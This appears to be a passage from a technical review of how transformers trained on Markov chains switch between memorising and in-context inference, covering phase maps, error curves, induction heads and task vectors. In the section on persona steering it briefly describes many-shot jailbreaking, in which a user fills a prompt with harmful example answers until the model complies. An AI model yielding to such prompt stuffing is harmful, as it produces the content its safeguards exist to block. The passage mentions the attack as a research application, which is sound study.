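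Suppose one network gives even odds to the staying chain and the switching chain from the example, while another treats every state as a fair coin toss. After a single A, both predict A and B with probability 0.5. If each network then repeatedly draws the next state from its own prediction and adds it to the context, the first soon settles into long runs or near-regular alternation, because each generated state is further evidence for one of the two chains. The second keeps producing fair coin tosses.

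Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, use this difference to recover a network's implicit prior, the collection of matrices that its behaviour implies are possible before it sees any data. They call a transformer Bayes-filtered if it is trained on sequences made by first drawing a task and then drawing data from it. They trained networks on K = 4 to 2,048 ten-state chains, much as in the original experiment, but with L = 1,024 and a special token at the start of each sequence.

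The method is called predictive Monte Carlo. The network generates 400 states starting from only the special token, and the experimenters estimate a transition matrix from those states with the add-one formula of bigram inference. That matrix is one sample from the implicit prior, and they collect 1,024 such samples. If generation starts from a prompt instead, the samples approximate the implicit posterior, which describes the transition matrices that remain plausible after the prompt. To sample the posterior, they used prompts of eight states, 16 from training chains and 16 from new ones, and generated 128 continuations of each prompt.

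They then compared the samples with two references, one that allows only the K training matrices and one that allows every matrix. One of their measures is the squared energy distance,

2⟨|U − V|⟩ − ⟨|U − U′|⟩ − ⟨|V − V′|⟩

where U and U′ are independent matrices sampled from the network, V and V′ are independent matrices from the reference, and |U − V| is the ordinary Euclidean distance between their entries. It is zero when the two collections have the same distribution.

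With four training chains, the implicit prior matched the training matrices, and the implicit posterior matched the memorising reference after prompts from both training chains and new ones. As K increased, the posterior moved from the memorising reference towards the generalising one. With eight chains, it came close to the generalising reference early in training and later moved to the memorising one. This is an example of transience, in which a network loses an ability to handle new chains as training continues.

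So the main contrast between memorising and generalising does not depend on comparing predictions. But these results are less detailed than the earlier maps. Neither reference represents a rule that counts single states, so an early stage of unigram inference could be mistaken for generalisation. That might explain why transience appeared at K = 8, whereas Park and colleagues found it mostly between 32 and 1,024 chains. The short prompts also limit the result when there are many chains, because with 2,048 chains and eight tokens, ideal retrieval and ideal inference make nearly the same predictions.

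The match was looser for Markov chains than for the linear regression and urn tasks in the same paper. Aswadi and colleagues point out that a matrix has 90 free numbers to recover, while the network has about as many weights as the urn network, which tracks only 11 numbers. Their references also leave out the probability of the first state, one of eight factors in the likelihood of a prompt. The length of the continuations probably matters too. A continuation of 400 states gives each row about 40 observations, and the add-one formula then turns a true probability of 0.5 into about 0.42 on average, so even a perfect network would give blurred samples.

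The samples may not represent a prior at all. The theory requires that the probability of a generated sequence depend only on its first state and its transition counts, and that every state keep recurring. An ideal predictor meets both conditions, but a trained network only approximates one, and the experimenters did not check whether it meets them. When the samples match a known reference, the match is good evidence that they do represent a prior. In linear regression, the samples for new tasks matched neither reference, and the experimenters could not tell whether the network differed from both or the method had failed.

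### Outputs, circuits and context length

A set of rules can fit a network's outputs well even if the network has no separate circuit for each rule. Gibson and colleagues showed this by forcing the second attention layer to weight all positions equally. This disables the induction head, a pair of attention layers that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads out what came next. When the residual stream had about C² = 100 dimensions, the altered network still went through all four phases, including bigram inference. Different mechanisms can therefore produce the same rule, so identifying the mechanism requires measuring attention and intervening directly on the network.

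LIA weights are also ambiguous about how a network combines rules. Weights of 0.5 for bigram retrieval and 0.5 for bigram inference could mean that the network blends them in every prediction, or that it uses one rule on half the sequences and the other on the rest. By the calculation above, complete switching would leave a squared error of about 0.25 × 0.016 = 0.004. That is close to the error reported at phase boundaries, so the published residuals cannot rule out switching there. A weight of zero doesn't prove that the circuit for a rule is absent, because the network may have built it and stopped using it.

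Context length is the least explored of the three axes because the main results of all these studies either fix it or average over it. A map made at 400 tokens does not show which rule the same network would follow at 20. Evidence of how the rule changes with context length comes mostly from error curves at selected values of K and s, which show how the network's error changes as the context grows and which rule's error it matches most closely.

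## What a trained network does as the context grows

Park and colleagues isolated the effect of context length by keeping the weights fixed. They plotted the error against context length for several values of K and s, alongside the curves of the four ideal rules.

As before, figures without a named source come from the formulas. In this section they use the KL divergence with the prediction as the first argument, as Park and colleagues do, so some differ from the earlier figures for the ideal rules.

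### Training chains and new chains

More context always lowers the error on training chains, but on new chains the error can fall, rise, or rise and then fall. Four reference values help in reading these curves:

| Prediction for a new ten-state chain | Error in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.1 for every state | 0.53 |
| The chain's own stationary distribution, whatever the current state | 0.48 |
| The matrix of a memorised chain picked at random | 0.90 |
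| Bigram inference after 400 tokens | about 0.1 |

On a new chain, a retrieving network's error starts near 0.53 and rises to between 0.6 and 0.9 as the network settles on one memorised chain. Counting transitions brings the error down towards 0.1, while counting states leaves it at 0.48.

A trained network often keeps using the same rule as the context grows. Park and colleagues took networks from different phases of their map and found that each network's error followed the curve of the phase's dominant rule, on both training chains and new ones. The match was closest in the bigram inference phase, where the error curves for training chains and new chains nearly coincide. In the retrieval phases, the two curves separate as the context grows.

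A match at context lengths other than the 400 tokens used for the phase map is further evidence that the network follows the rule. This evidence is weaker for short contexts, where the rules make similar predictions.

### Early ascent: retrieving the wrong chain

In some networks, the error on new chains rises over the first stretch of context and then falls, which researchers call early ascent. Park and colleagues summarize the effect using K = 32 and a network trained long enough that bigram retrieval dominates at short context. A separate map of the error for K = 16 shows the same rise and fall at step 26,357, about a quarter of the way through training. In the corresponding map for K = 64, the rises and falls they point out occur over training steps rather than over context length.

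Under the proposed explanation, the network uses bigram retrieval at short context, so its error on a new chain rises as it settles on a wrong transition matrix. At longer context, it shifts towards unigram inference and recovers the lost accuracy.

If this explanation is right, the recovery is modest. Unigram inference ends at 0.48 nats, only slightly better than the uniform guess at the start. If the network had switched to bigram inference, the error would have fallen to about 0.1 by 400 tokens.

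Retrieval could also account for part of the fall in error. After ten tokens, a chain on the list may rank first because of a few lucky transitions, and a longer context makes the chosen chain more likely to be the nearest one. But with only 16 or 32 chains, even the nearest is usually worse than a uniform guess, so a second rule is needed to explain an error that ends below its starting value.

The switch must depend on the contents of the context as well as its length, because the same network's error on training chains keeps falling at the lengths where it supposedly stops using retrieval on new chains. Perhaps the network switches when no memorised chain fits the context well.

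### Bounded efficacy: learning from a shuffled context

The second documented switch appears when experimenters shuffle the context. A longer shuffled context lowers the error at first, but beyond some length the error rises slightly. Park and colleagues found this effect, called bounded efficacy, in a network that combines unigram retrieval with bigram inference.

The chain from the opening example shows why shuffling affects the two rules so differently. It stays in A with probability 0.9, stays in B with probability 0.5, and spends five sixths of its time in A. Suppose the network has memorised this chain and its mirror image, with A and B swapped. Each A in the context multiplies the odds in favour of the original chain by five, and each B divides them by five, so ten As and two Bs favour it by 5⁸, or 390,625 to 1. Shuffling doesn't change these counts, so unigram retrieval still picks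 the right matrix after 12 tokens and correctly predicts that B follows B half the time.

Bigram inference treats the shuffled order as if it were the real order. In a long shuffled sequence, the state after a B is another B only one time in six, because B makes up one sixth of the sequence. As the network counts these transitions more accurately, it predicts one sixth more confidently instead of one half. The final error is 0.06 nats in this example and 0.48 nats for random ten-state chains. Retrieval alone would have brought the error close to zero.

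Park and colleagues' account is slightly inconsistent about which chains the test used. Their caption gives the error on new chains, but they attribute the early improvement to the network finding roughly the right solution by unigram retrieval, and a new chain's matrix is not on the list to be retrieved. On new chains, state counts could lower the error only from roughly 0.53 to 0.48 nats. The retrieval explanation fits training chains much better.

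### The same two effects in earlier work

Both effects were known from other settings. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) trained small language models on text from a mixture of hidden Markov models. In a hidden Markov model, each state of an unseen Markov chain emits a visible token. The prompts were independent examples separated by a delimiter, and the model had to complete the last one.

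Accuracy usually rose with more examples. But with 12 hidden Markov models, a vocabulary of 100 tokens and nearly deterministic transitions, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, and then could recover as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspected that the prompt format caused the drop. A prompt strings together unrelated examples, which creates transitions that rarely occur in the training text, and these might interfere with the model's predictions at first.

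Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, proposed a different cause, namely that a few examples can lead the model to retrieve the wrong skill. They gave GPT-3.5 an English question about the colour of an apple with its Korean translation, followed by an English question about the colour of a banana. The model answered the second question in Korean when it should have translated it. They also cited GPT-3's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, which was 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several.

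They derived the effect for linear regression. The training tasks come in groups. Within group m, the coefficients scatter around a centre wₘ with variance σ_w², and the labels contain noise with variance σ_y². The optimal predictor does two things with n examples. It changes the weights of the groups, favouring those that fit the examples, and it moves each group's centre towards the coefficients that the examples imply. For a single coefficient w\*, noiseless examples and inputs whose squares average 1, the new centre is

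w̃ₘ = (wₘ + nδw\*) / (1 + nδ), with δ = σ_w² / σ_y²

If δ = 0.01, a centre has moved halfway to w\* after 100 examples. The group weights change much faster, roughly exponentially in n. The predictor therefore first selects a group (retrieval) and only later learns the task (inference).

Early ascent occurs if the first stage selects a bad group. In the theorem, the "most misleading" group is the one whose inputs and coefficients together look most like the examples. If relying on that group alone is worse than predicting without any examples, and the groups are narrow enough, the error must exceed its starting value for some number of examples. In a numerical example, retrieval dominated and the error rose up to 32 examples, and then learning reduced the error.

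The analysis of bounded efficacy considers examples whose labels come from a slightly wrong function. It bounds the error on the intended task by a sum of two terms. One shrinks exponentially as the predictor identifies the right group. The other grows as n²δ², up to a ceiling, because the predictor gradually learns the wrong labels. The sum falls at first and rises later.

Lin and Lee tested this on GPT-4 with addition problems whose answers followed an altered rule, which they call biased addition. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers under each rule.

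| Number of examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by ordinary addition | 75.0 | 36.2 | 33.9 | 49.3 | 79.3 | 85.1 |
| Judged by the altered rule | 100.0 | 98.3 | 95.9 | 60.5 | 24.4 | 16.8 |

Two examples of an altered addition rule made GPT-4 better at ordinary addition, apparently because they showed that the task was addition. Somewhere between four and eight examples, the altered rule became more common in its answers than ordinary addition. Assuming the two rules never give the same answer, about 90% of answers followed one or the other at four examples and 98% at sixteen, so the model was mostly selecting between these two rules.

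The theory also applies to examples with random labels. Earlier experiments had used up to 32 examples and found that random labels worked almost as well as true ones. When Lin and Lee tested more examples, using models with longer context windows, the error with random labels began to rise.

### What the Markov chains add

In the Markov experiment, early ascent can't come from an unfamiliar format, the cause that Xie and colleagues suspected. The sequences have no delimiters or separate examples, and a test sequence looks just like a training sequence except that its matrix is new. Format may well explain early ascent in Xie and colleagues' own data, where the prompts came from concepts that the model had been trained on. When they tested entirely new concepts, more examples didn't help.

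It also shows the effect in a network that is not optimal. Lin and Lee assume a perfectly trained predictor, whose late improvement comes from the width of the task groups. In the mixture of K chains, each "group" is a single matrix with no width, so δ = 0 and the optimal predictor can change the groups' weights but not their centres. It would keep retrieving on a new chain however long the context became. If the network falls back on counting, it is using a rule that is suboptimal on the training data. A theory of the optimal predictor alone cannot explain that, so the explanation has to involve how the network learned.

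The final errors also differ. In noiseless regression, learning from the context eventually brings the error to zero, whereas in the Markov version of early ascent the error stops falling at the limit of unigram inference. This can happen because the Markov task provides two separate kinds of evidence, state counts and transition counts, which regression on independent examples lacks. Shuffling the context can therefore disrupt the transition counts while preserving the state counts.

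The Markov results are less quantitative than the theory. Lin and Lee give inequalities for when the error must rise. Park and colleagues present error curves and explain them using their phase diagram, but they haven't tested that explanation by disabling one of the rules and checking whether the rise or the fall disappears.

### How sharp are the switches?

Park and colleagues write that changing the context size or training can produce transitions between rules, some of them sharp. For early ascent, they describe a mixture of bigram retrieval and unigram inference that varies with context length, which suggests that the change is gradual.

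The ideal rules give some idea of how abrupt the changes might be. When bigram retrieval chooses between the true chain and one typical rival, the evidence grows by 0.9 nats per token, so the odds take about five tokens to go from 9 to 1 against the true chain to 9 to 1 in its favour. With state counts, this takes about 50 tokens. Either change could look abrupt in a single sequence, but the timing varies between sequences, so a curve averaged over 30 chains smooths it out. Bigram inference has no abrupt change to smooth out, because its error falls gradually.

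The average curve can therefore be smooth even if individual sequences switch abruptly. Recording which rule fits best at each position in individual sequences could show whether the switches are abrupt or gradual.

The main phase maps in Park et al. and Gibson et al. fix the context length or average over it, so they do not show how the boundary depends on context length t. The maps for K = 16 and K = 64 have context length as an axis, but they plot the error, and different rules can produce the same error. Tracing the boundary would require repeating the four-rule fit at many context lengths for each saved network. This needs no further training, but the fitted weights would be uncertain at short lengths, where the rules make similar predictions.

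*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025), a study of how transformers choose between simple and complex hypotheses, comes close to such a test for another pair of rules. Its transformer was trained on 200-token sequences from first-order chains and from second-order chains, whose next state depends on the last two states. On first-order sequences, the gap between bigram and trigram statistics widened as the context got shorter. This makes sense because trigram counts spread the same tokens over more cases. With ten states and 200 tokens, each pair of neighbouring states appears only about twice.

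Those two rules are therefore easier to tell apart in short contexts, whereas retrieval and inference from the K-chain mixture look more alike. The same study also trained a network on 50-token sequences from two artificial grammars. The network could still identify the right grammar from slightly shorter contexts, but it performed worse when the context was very short.

### Contexts of equal length can carry different amounts of evidence

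The number of tokens is only a rough measure of the evidence in a context. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, worked out how much correlated examples are worth in linear regression. If the final input is independent of the earlier ones, a correlated context of length t gives the same error as an independent context of length

t_eff = t(1 + v) / (r + v)

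Here v is the variance of the label noise, and r measures how strongly the inputs are correlated. r is the sum of a position's squared correlations with all positions, including itself, averaged over positions, so independent inputs have r = 1. If r = 2 and v = 0.5, 400 correlated examples are equivalent to 240 independent ones.

The derivation assumes a simplified kind of attention and correlations whose range doesn't grow with the context. Letey and colleagues found that correlating the final input with the context reduced the error, especially for the softmax attention that ordinary transformers use.

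This formula doesn't apply directly to Markov chains, but counting states has the same problem. A two-state chain that stays where it is with probability 0.9 produces long runs of the same state, so 400 tokens give only as much information about its stationary distribution as 44 independent draws. Transition counts don't have this problem, since each departure from a state is a fresh draw from the same row of the transition matrix. In random ten-state chains, a state has little effect on what follows after a few tokens, so the loss is small in the main experiments. In a set of slowly changing chains, both unigram rules would need much more context.

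Older context can also make predictions worse. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on linear and quadratic functions of two variables, then tested them on prompts that switched from one type of function to the other, which no training sequence had done. The prompts had up to 20 examples before the switch and up to 20 after it. The more linear examples came first, the worse the network predicted the quadratic function. Additional quadratic examples reduced the error, but each helped less than the one before.

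The order of training mattered too. Networks trained on linear functions and then quadratic ones recovered fastest on quadratic functions. Networks trained on a random mixture of both throughout were the least robust, which surprised Rød and colleagues.

A good predictor should show some of this slowness. After 100 tokens from one memorised chain, ideal bigram retrieval favours that chain over a typical rival by about 90 nats. If the sequence then switches to the rival, evidence for the rival builds at the same rate, so the odds are even only after another 100 tokens. Bigram inference also recovers slowly, because it gives old and new transitions equal weight. This is correct for a network trained only on sequences that each come from a single chain, so slow recovery alone isn't evidence of a fault.

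### Pretrained language models

Large language models can also continue a random Markov sequence without being trained on this particular task. Park and colleagues tested the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1, released in 2024. They drew a ten-state matrix in the usual way, generated 300 sequences and wrote the states as the digits 0 to 9, separated by commas. They compared the models' probabilities for the ten digits with the true matrix.

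When the prompt didn't mention Markov chains, the models' errors lay between those of unigram and bigram inference. The models therefore used some information about transitions, and larger models did better. Two other prompts stated that the sequence was Markovian, and one of them added that the next state depends only on the previous one. These statements clearly helped the 70-billion-parameter model.

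A model whose error falls between those of two rules is not necessarily mixing them. It could get the same error by counting transitions but keeping its predictions too close to uniform. Retrieval is unlikely here, since there is no reason to expect a random ten-state matrix in the training text. Park and colleagues suggest fitting the rules to the models' predictions, but they did this only for their small networks.

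In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model's choice between two familiar kinds of behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates. They mainly used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and asked it whether it would say certain statements. Before each question, they gave it up to 128 similar questions with answers that all fitted one persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The matching answer was yes for half of the statements and no for the rest, so the model couldn't succeed by always giving the same answer.

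The second influence the experimenters varied was activation steering. They computed the average difference between the model's internal activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, then added m times that difference to the activations while the model ran. A positive m pushes the model towards the persona and a negative m pushes it away.

Their model treats the probability p of an answer that fits the persona as a belief that the persona applies. After n examples,

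log [p / (1 − p)] = am + b + γn^(1−α)

The number b is the model's initial leaning, which is strongly negative for these personas, and a is the effect of steering. The last term is the evidence from the examples. An ideal observer's evidence would grow in proportion to n, as it does for bigram retrieval. The exponent 1 − α makes the model's evidence grow more slowly, so later examples count for less.

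From this formula Bigelow and colleagues get the number of examples at which the two behaviours are equally likely:

n\* = [−(am + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, p reaches 50% after 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces this to 16 examples, and steering that subtracts 2 increases it to 64. Without steering, p rises from 10% to 90% between about 14 and 67 examples, which is fairly gradual on a linear axis. The change looks more sudden on the logarithmic axis that researchers often use for the number of examples.

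Bigelow and colleagues fitted a, b, γ and α to part of the data and predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths they had left out. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98 across five personas, and the correlation for the tipping points n\* was 0.97. Plotted against steering strength, the tipping points give the kind of boundary in context length that the Markov maps lack. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such predictions could help with many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills a long prompt with examples of harmful answers until the model gives one too.

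The formula fits averages over many prompts better than individual responses, so it does not show that the model's behaviour changes smoothly within a single conversation. It also covers only the choice between a persona and no persona, whereas the options in the Markov experiment are K memorised chains and counting, and the same curve can show two successive switches. Two other models of similar size, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, were also tested, and a task with relabelled sentiment categories gave similar results to the personas. Steering had no clear effect in some models, including Phi-4-mini, and in Llama the formula stopped fitting when steering was very strong.

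## The circuits that carry out the four rules

Gibson and colleagues traced how their two-layer networks compute their answers, which the fits and error curves described so far don't show. They found a different circuit for each rule, meaning the set of connections between components that the network needs to make its predictions.

| Rule | First attention layer | First MLP | Second attention layer | Second MLP |
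|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | averages the context | turns the average into a prediction | not needed | not needed |
| Unigram retrieval | averages the context | combines the average with the current state | small role | helps retrieve the memorised row |
| Bigram inference | copies the previous state | encodes the pair of states | finds what followed the current state | turns the result into a prediction |
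| Bigram retrieval | copies the previous state | encodes the pair of states | averages the encoded pairs | retrieves the memorised row |

As before, figures without a named source come from the formulas.

### Removing one connection at a time

The residual stream is a running total of the components' outputs, so the input to each component can be split into contributions from the components before it. Gibson and colleagues treated each contribution as a connection. They also separated the parts of attention that set the weights from the part that carries the content, which gave 23 connections in all.

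They ran a trained network on 512 sequences and stored the vector that passed along each connection. Then they ran it again, replacing one of these vectors with its average over all the sequences. The average contains nothing specific to any one sequence, so the replacement cuts the connection without otherwise disrupting the network. The KL divergence between the original and the altered predictions measures how much the connection matters.

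Next they cut all the unimportant connections at once, then adjusted the result by adding or removing single connections. In the final circuits, removing any connection made the predictions worse, and adding another helped little.

The circuits for the two retrieval rules come from a network trained on 32 chains, and those for the inference rules come from one trained on 1,024. But in networks that had learned bigram retrieval on 64 or 128 chains, the simple circuit performed poorly, and restoring connections improved it only gradually. These networks' components apparently depend on each other in ways the simple circuit leaves out.

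### Counting states

In both unigram rules, the first attention layer spreads its weight almost evenly over the context. For the context AAAABBBB, this produces a vector that represents half As and half Bs.

In unigram inference, the first MLP turns this average directly into a prediction. Cutting the connections that carry the current state makes almost no difference, as expected, since this rule predicts the same thing after every state.

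In unigram retrieval, the first MLP also receives the current state, and the two MLPs together produce the row for that state from a memorised matrix. Gibson and colleagues tested whether the average identifies the chain by replacing it with the average from another chain's sequence. The network then predicted from the other chain's matrix.

The bigram rules need two rounds of attention. The first brings neighbouring states together at one position, and the second combines these pairs across the context. Neither bigram phase appeared in a network trained with only one layer.

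### The induction head

Bigram inference uses the induction head mentioned earlier, which researchers first identified in large language models.

Gibson and colleagues describe its core with two numbers, δ and β, in a simplified network that has no MLPs. The first layer's score depends only on position:

score₁(n, i) = δ if i = n − 1, and 0 otherwise

If δ is large, nearly all the attention at position n falls on position n − 1. Each position then holds its own state and, in a separate part of the residual stream, a copy of the previous one. The second layer compares these copies with the current state x_t:

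score₂(t, i) = β Σₘ A₁(i, m), summed over positions m ≤ i where xₘ = x_t

The sum is the share of position i's first-layer attention that fell on the same state as x_t. With a large δ, it is close to 1 if the current state came just before position i, and close to 0 otherwise. The output adds up the second layer's attention on each state:

q(j) = Σᵢ A₂(t, i), summed over positions i where xᵢ = j

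The context AAAABBBB goes through the circuit as follows.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B |
| Copy of the previous state | none | A | A | A | A | B | B | B |
| Copy matches the current state, B | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

If β is also large, positions 6, 7 and 8 each get a third of the attention. All three hold a B, so the output gives B a probability of 1. In ABABABAB, the matches are positions 3, 5 and 7. All three hold an A, so the output gives B a probability of 0. If only one of the three matches held an A, the output would be two thirds B and one third A.

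The bigram inference formula gives 0.8 for AAAABBBB because it adds one imaginary transition to each state. The later MLP has to make this correction and convert the shares into the form the final softmax requires. The right correction depends on the number of matches, but the average is the same for three matches as for 300, so an MLP that received only the average could not compute the correction exactly.

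A smaller β softens the prediction. At β = 2, the three matches get 82% of the attention and the probability of B drops to 0.85. At β = 0, the second layer gives equal weight to every position, which produces the same output as unigram inference.

In the full network, the traced circuit compares the current state with the copied ones mainly through the first MLP, whereas the usual account has the second attention layer compare them directly. The readout also runs mainly through this MLP, which may clean up the pairs or re-encode them.

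### What the attention weights look like

An induction head is visible in the attention weights. Gibson and colleagues measured the average first-layer attention on the previous state, and the total second-layer attention on positions that follow an earlier occurrence of the current state. They also calculated the effective number of positions to which each layer attends,

exp(−Σᵢ A(n, i) log A(n, i))

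with the sum averaged over sequences before taking the exponential. It equals 256 if a layer spreads its attention evenly over 256 positions, and 1 if a single position gets everything.

The first layer attends to many positions in the unigram phases and concentrates on the previous state in both bigram phases. The two bigram phases differ in the second layer, which attends to the matches in bigram inference and broadly to the whole context in bigram retrieval. Mapping these attention measurements over K and s gave much the same regions as comparing predictions.

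Park and colleagues had seen this sequence of patterns in a network with one attention head per layer, trained on 64 chains. At step 189, when unigram inference dominated, both layers spread their attention widely. By step 855, the first layer attended almost only to the previous state, and the second layer's attention peaked exactly at the states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. At step 110,133, when bigram retrieval dominated, the second layer's attention was nearly uniform again. The first layer still attended to the previous state, but also partly to the current one.

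In networks at the boundaries between phases, a weighted average of the attention maps from the two neighbouring phases closely matched the real map. This suggests that the network blends the two rules within a sequence. If it used one rule on some sequences and the other on the rest, each map should look like the map from one of the two neighbouring phases.

Park and colleagues call their evidence preliminary because an attention map shows where information could flow but not whether the prediction depends on it. The later experiments test this dependence by cutting connections and replacing vectors.

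### The task recognition head

Bigram retrieval also starts by copying the previous state. The first MLP then encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a vector λ, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the context:

φ_t = [1 / (t − 1)] Σᵢ λ(xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ), with i running from 2 to t

The average φ_t is called the task vector because it identifies the chain, or "task", that produced the sequence. The second MLP, written ψ below, combines it with the current state to produce the prediction:

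q = ψ(x_t, φ_t)

Gibson and colleagues call this circuit a task recognition head. Previous work had found task vectors in large language models, but no circuit that produces them.

The staying chain and the switching chain from the earlier example show how it could work. Suppose λ is a single number, +1 for a pair of equal states and −1 for a pair of different ones. AAAABBBB has six stays and one switch, so its task vector is (6 − 1)/7, or about 0.71. This is closer to the staying chain's long-run average of 0.8 than to the switching chain's −0.8, so the second MLP selects the staying chain. Since the current state is B, it gives another B a probability of 0.9. For ABABABAB the task vector is −1, so the second MLP selects the switching chain and gives another B a probability of 0.1.

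The encoding has to be nonlinear. If λ were a sum of one term for the previous state and one for the current state, its average would depend only on how often each state occurs in each of those two positions. In both AAAABBBB and ABABABAB, the previous state is A four times and B three times, and the current state is A three times and B four times, so their task vectors would be identical. Attention can only take weighted sums, so the circuit needs the first MLP.

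The most direct test of this account swaps task vectors between sequences. Gibson and colleagues stored the second attention layer's output on a sequence from one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another. In the two-state example, inserting −1 during AAAABBBB would lower the probability of another B from 0.9 to 0.1. As in this example, the trained network's predictions matched the other chain's matrix, in the row for the current state of the sequence being processed. The swap also worked for 64 and 128 chains, even though the simple circuit is incomplete there.

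During training, the task vectors of different chains also became easier to tell apart. In a two-dimensional projection for K = 64, they started as overlapping clouds and ended as separate clusters. Identifying one of K equally likely chains takes log₂ K bits, or five bits for K = 32, and the estimated information in the task vector rose towards this maximum. The estimate comes from the pair encodings and assumes normally distributed noise in a context of about 128 tokens. The published curves leave out K = 64, where the estimate fell late in training, probably because of the estimation method.

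A task vector could identify the chain by storing a compressed table of transition counts. To test this, the experimenters trained linear decoders to recover either the chain's identity or the transition frequencies from the task vector, and compared the results with those for vectors optimised for only one of these purposes. When K was small enough for the network's width, the network's task vectors carried more information about the chain's identity than vectors optimised for transition frequencies did. They never carried more information about transition frequencies than vectors optimised for identity did. The network therefore seems to store which memorised chains fit the context rather than the transition counts.

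### Memorised matrices in the neurons

If retrieval uses memorised matrices, their rows should be somewhere in the weights. Park and colleagues looked for them in the 256 neurons of the last MLP. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. They passed each vector through the network's output layer to get a probability for each state, and looked for the neuron whose probabilities best matched a given row of a transition matrix.

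The table shows the average KL divergence between the row and the best neuron, over 100 random rows.

| Network | Rows from training chains | Rows from new chains |
|---|---|---|
| K = 4 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| K = 64 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| K = 2,048 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

An untrained network scored 0.34. The comparison with new chains is more informative, because the best of 256 neurons will resemble almost any row to some extent. That comparison gives good evidence of memorised rows for four chains but weak evidence for 64, although the network's predictions fit bigram retrieval in both cases.

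This is unsurprising, since four chains have 40 rows but 64 chains have 640, too many for each row to have its own neuron, so the network has to combine neurons. Park and colleagues added up the outputs of the most active neurons and found that reconstructing a row took more neurons as K increased.

### What a longer context changes

An induction head averages over more matches when the context is longer. With ten states, it finds about two matches in a 20-token context and about 40 in a 400-token one. With two matches, its estimate of the probability of any next state can only be 0, one half or 1. If the true probability is 0.3, the standard error of the estimate is 0.32 after two matches and 0.07 after 40.

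The task vector averages over every pair in the context, including those that don't involve the current state. At 400 tokens, that is 399 pairs instead of about 40. Gibson and colleagues derive how much the task vector varies between sequences from the same chain:

Cov(φ_t) ≈ (1/t) E [diag(p) − p pᵀ] Eᵀ

Each column of E encodes one pair of states, and p lists how often the chain produces each pair. The formula treats the pairs as independent draws. Neighbouring pairs share a state, so the exact covariance differs, but it also shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

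In the two-state example, the staying chain's task vector has a mean of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.23 for seven pairs and 0.03 for 399 pairs. The switching chain's mean is 1.6 away, so even seven pairs are usually enough to identify the chain.

On a new chain, the task vector becomes just as stable, but it settles at a point that belongs to none of the memorised chains. If the second MLP can produce only memorised rows and mixtures of them, this would explain why retrieval's error rises on new chains.

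None of these experiments shows a network changing circuits as the context grows. The tests that cut connections average over all positions in the sequence, and the effective number of positions is measured at the end of the sequence. Repeating both measurements at separate context lengths could show whether early ascent, for example, comes from a switch between a task recognition head and another circuit.

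### Following the posterior through the context

Yan and colleagues did follow a network's internal state from position to position. Their Markov experiment used six states, sequences of 192 tokens and a six-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream. They defined a chain's task vector θₖ as the average residual stream after a long context from chain k, minus the average over all chains. θₖ is therefore a property of the chain, whereas φ_t above is a property of a particular sequence.

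With three training chains, the residual stream h_t in most layers was close to a sum of three parts:

h_t ≈ μ_t + Σₖ wₖ θₖ + ν(x_t)

Here μ_t is the average at position t, ν(x_t) depends on the current state, and the weights wₖ are non-negative and add up to 1. The three task vectors are the corners of a triangle. With little context, their weighted sum lies near the middle, and it moves towards the true chain's corner as evidence accumulates.

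The weights closely followed the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each chain given the context, as they would in bigram retrieval. They did so over the whole range of context lengths, which is stronger evidence of Bayesian retrieval than a good prediction at the end of the sequence.

At the last position, the chain and the current state together explained between 92.9% and 99.5% of the variance in the residual stream, depending on the layer. The sum of three parts explained only 60% and 52% of the variance in the last two layers, because by then the residual stream largely contains the prediction. The prediction depends on the combination of chain and current state, so it can't be split into one part for each. Task vectors were clearest in the middle layers.

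To test whether these weights affect the output, Yan and colleagues replaced them with random ones and compared the network's predictions with the corresponding mixture of the three chains. The KL divergence was 0.06 nats, down from 0.23 without the replacement. When they assigned the task vectors to the wrong chains or rotated the triangle, the divergence was between 0.14 and 0.20.

### New chains use other directions

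To study new chains, Yan and colleagues trained networks on a different mixture, in which three common chains supplied 90% of the sequences and up to 1,024 rare chains shared the other 10%. They then measured how much of the residual stream lay in the plane of the three common chains' task vectors when the input came from a new chain.

The share was high in every network at the start of training. It stayed high when there were few rare chains but fell close to zero when there were many. This means that with enough chains, the network learned to represent new chains in a subspace nearly orthogonal to the task vectors.

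A low share is weak evidence by itself, because a random direction in 128 dimensions has on average only 1.6% of its squared length in a given plane. Interventions provide better evidence. Yan and colleagues searched for a small set of directions, perpendicular to the task vectors, that mattered most for predicting the rare chains. They then suppressed either these directions or the task-vector plane. The table shows how much the loss increased, as a percentage of the improvement that context normally brings.

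| Suppressed directions | Common chains | New chains |
|---|---|---|
| Task-vector plane | 132.0% | 13.1% |
| Directions found by the search | 2.1% | 99.6% |

Suppressing random directions instead caused a loss of 3.0%. A value above 100% means that the network did worse than it would have without any context. In the search-based test, the experimenters subtracted more than the full component, which reverses it rather than just removing it, so the percentages may overstate the effect of removal. The two rows still differ clearly, which shows that memorised chains and new ones depend on largely separate directions within the same network.

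### A task recognition head can also generalise

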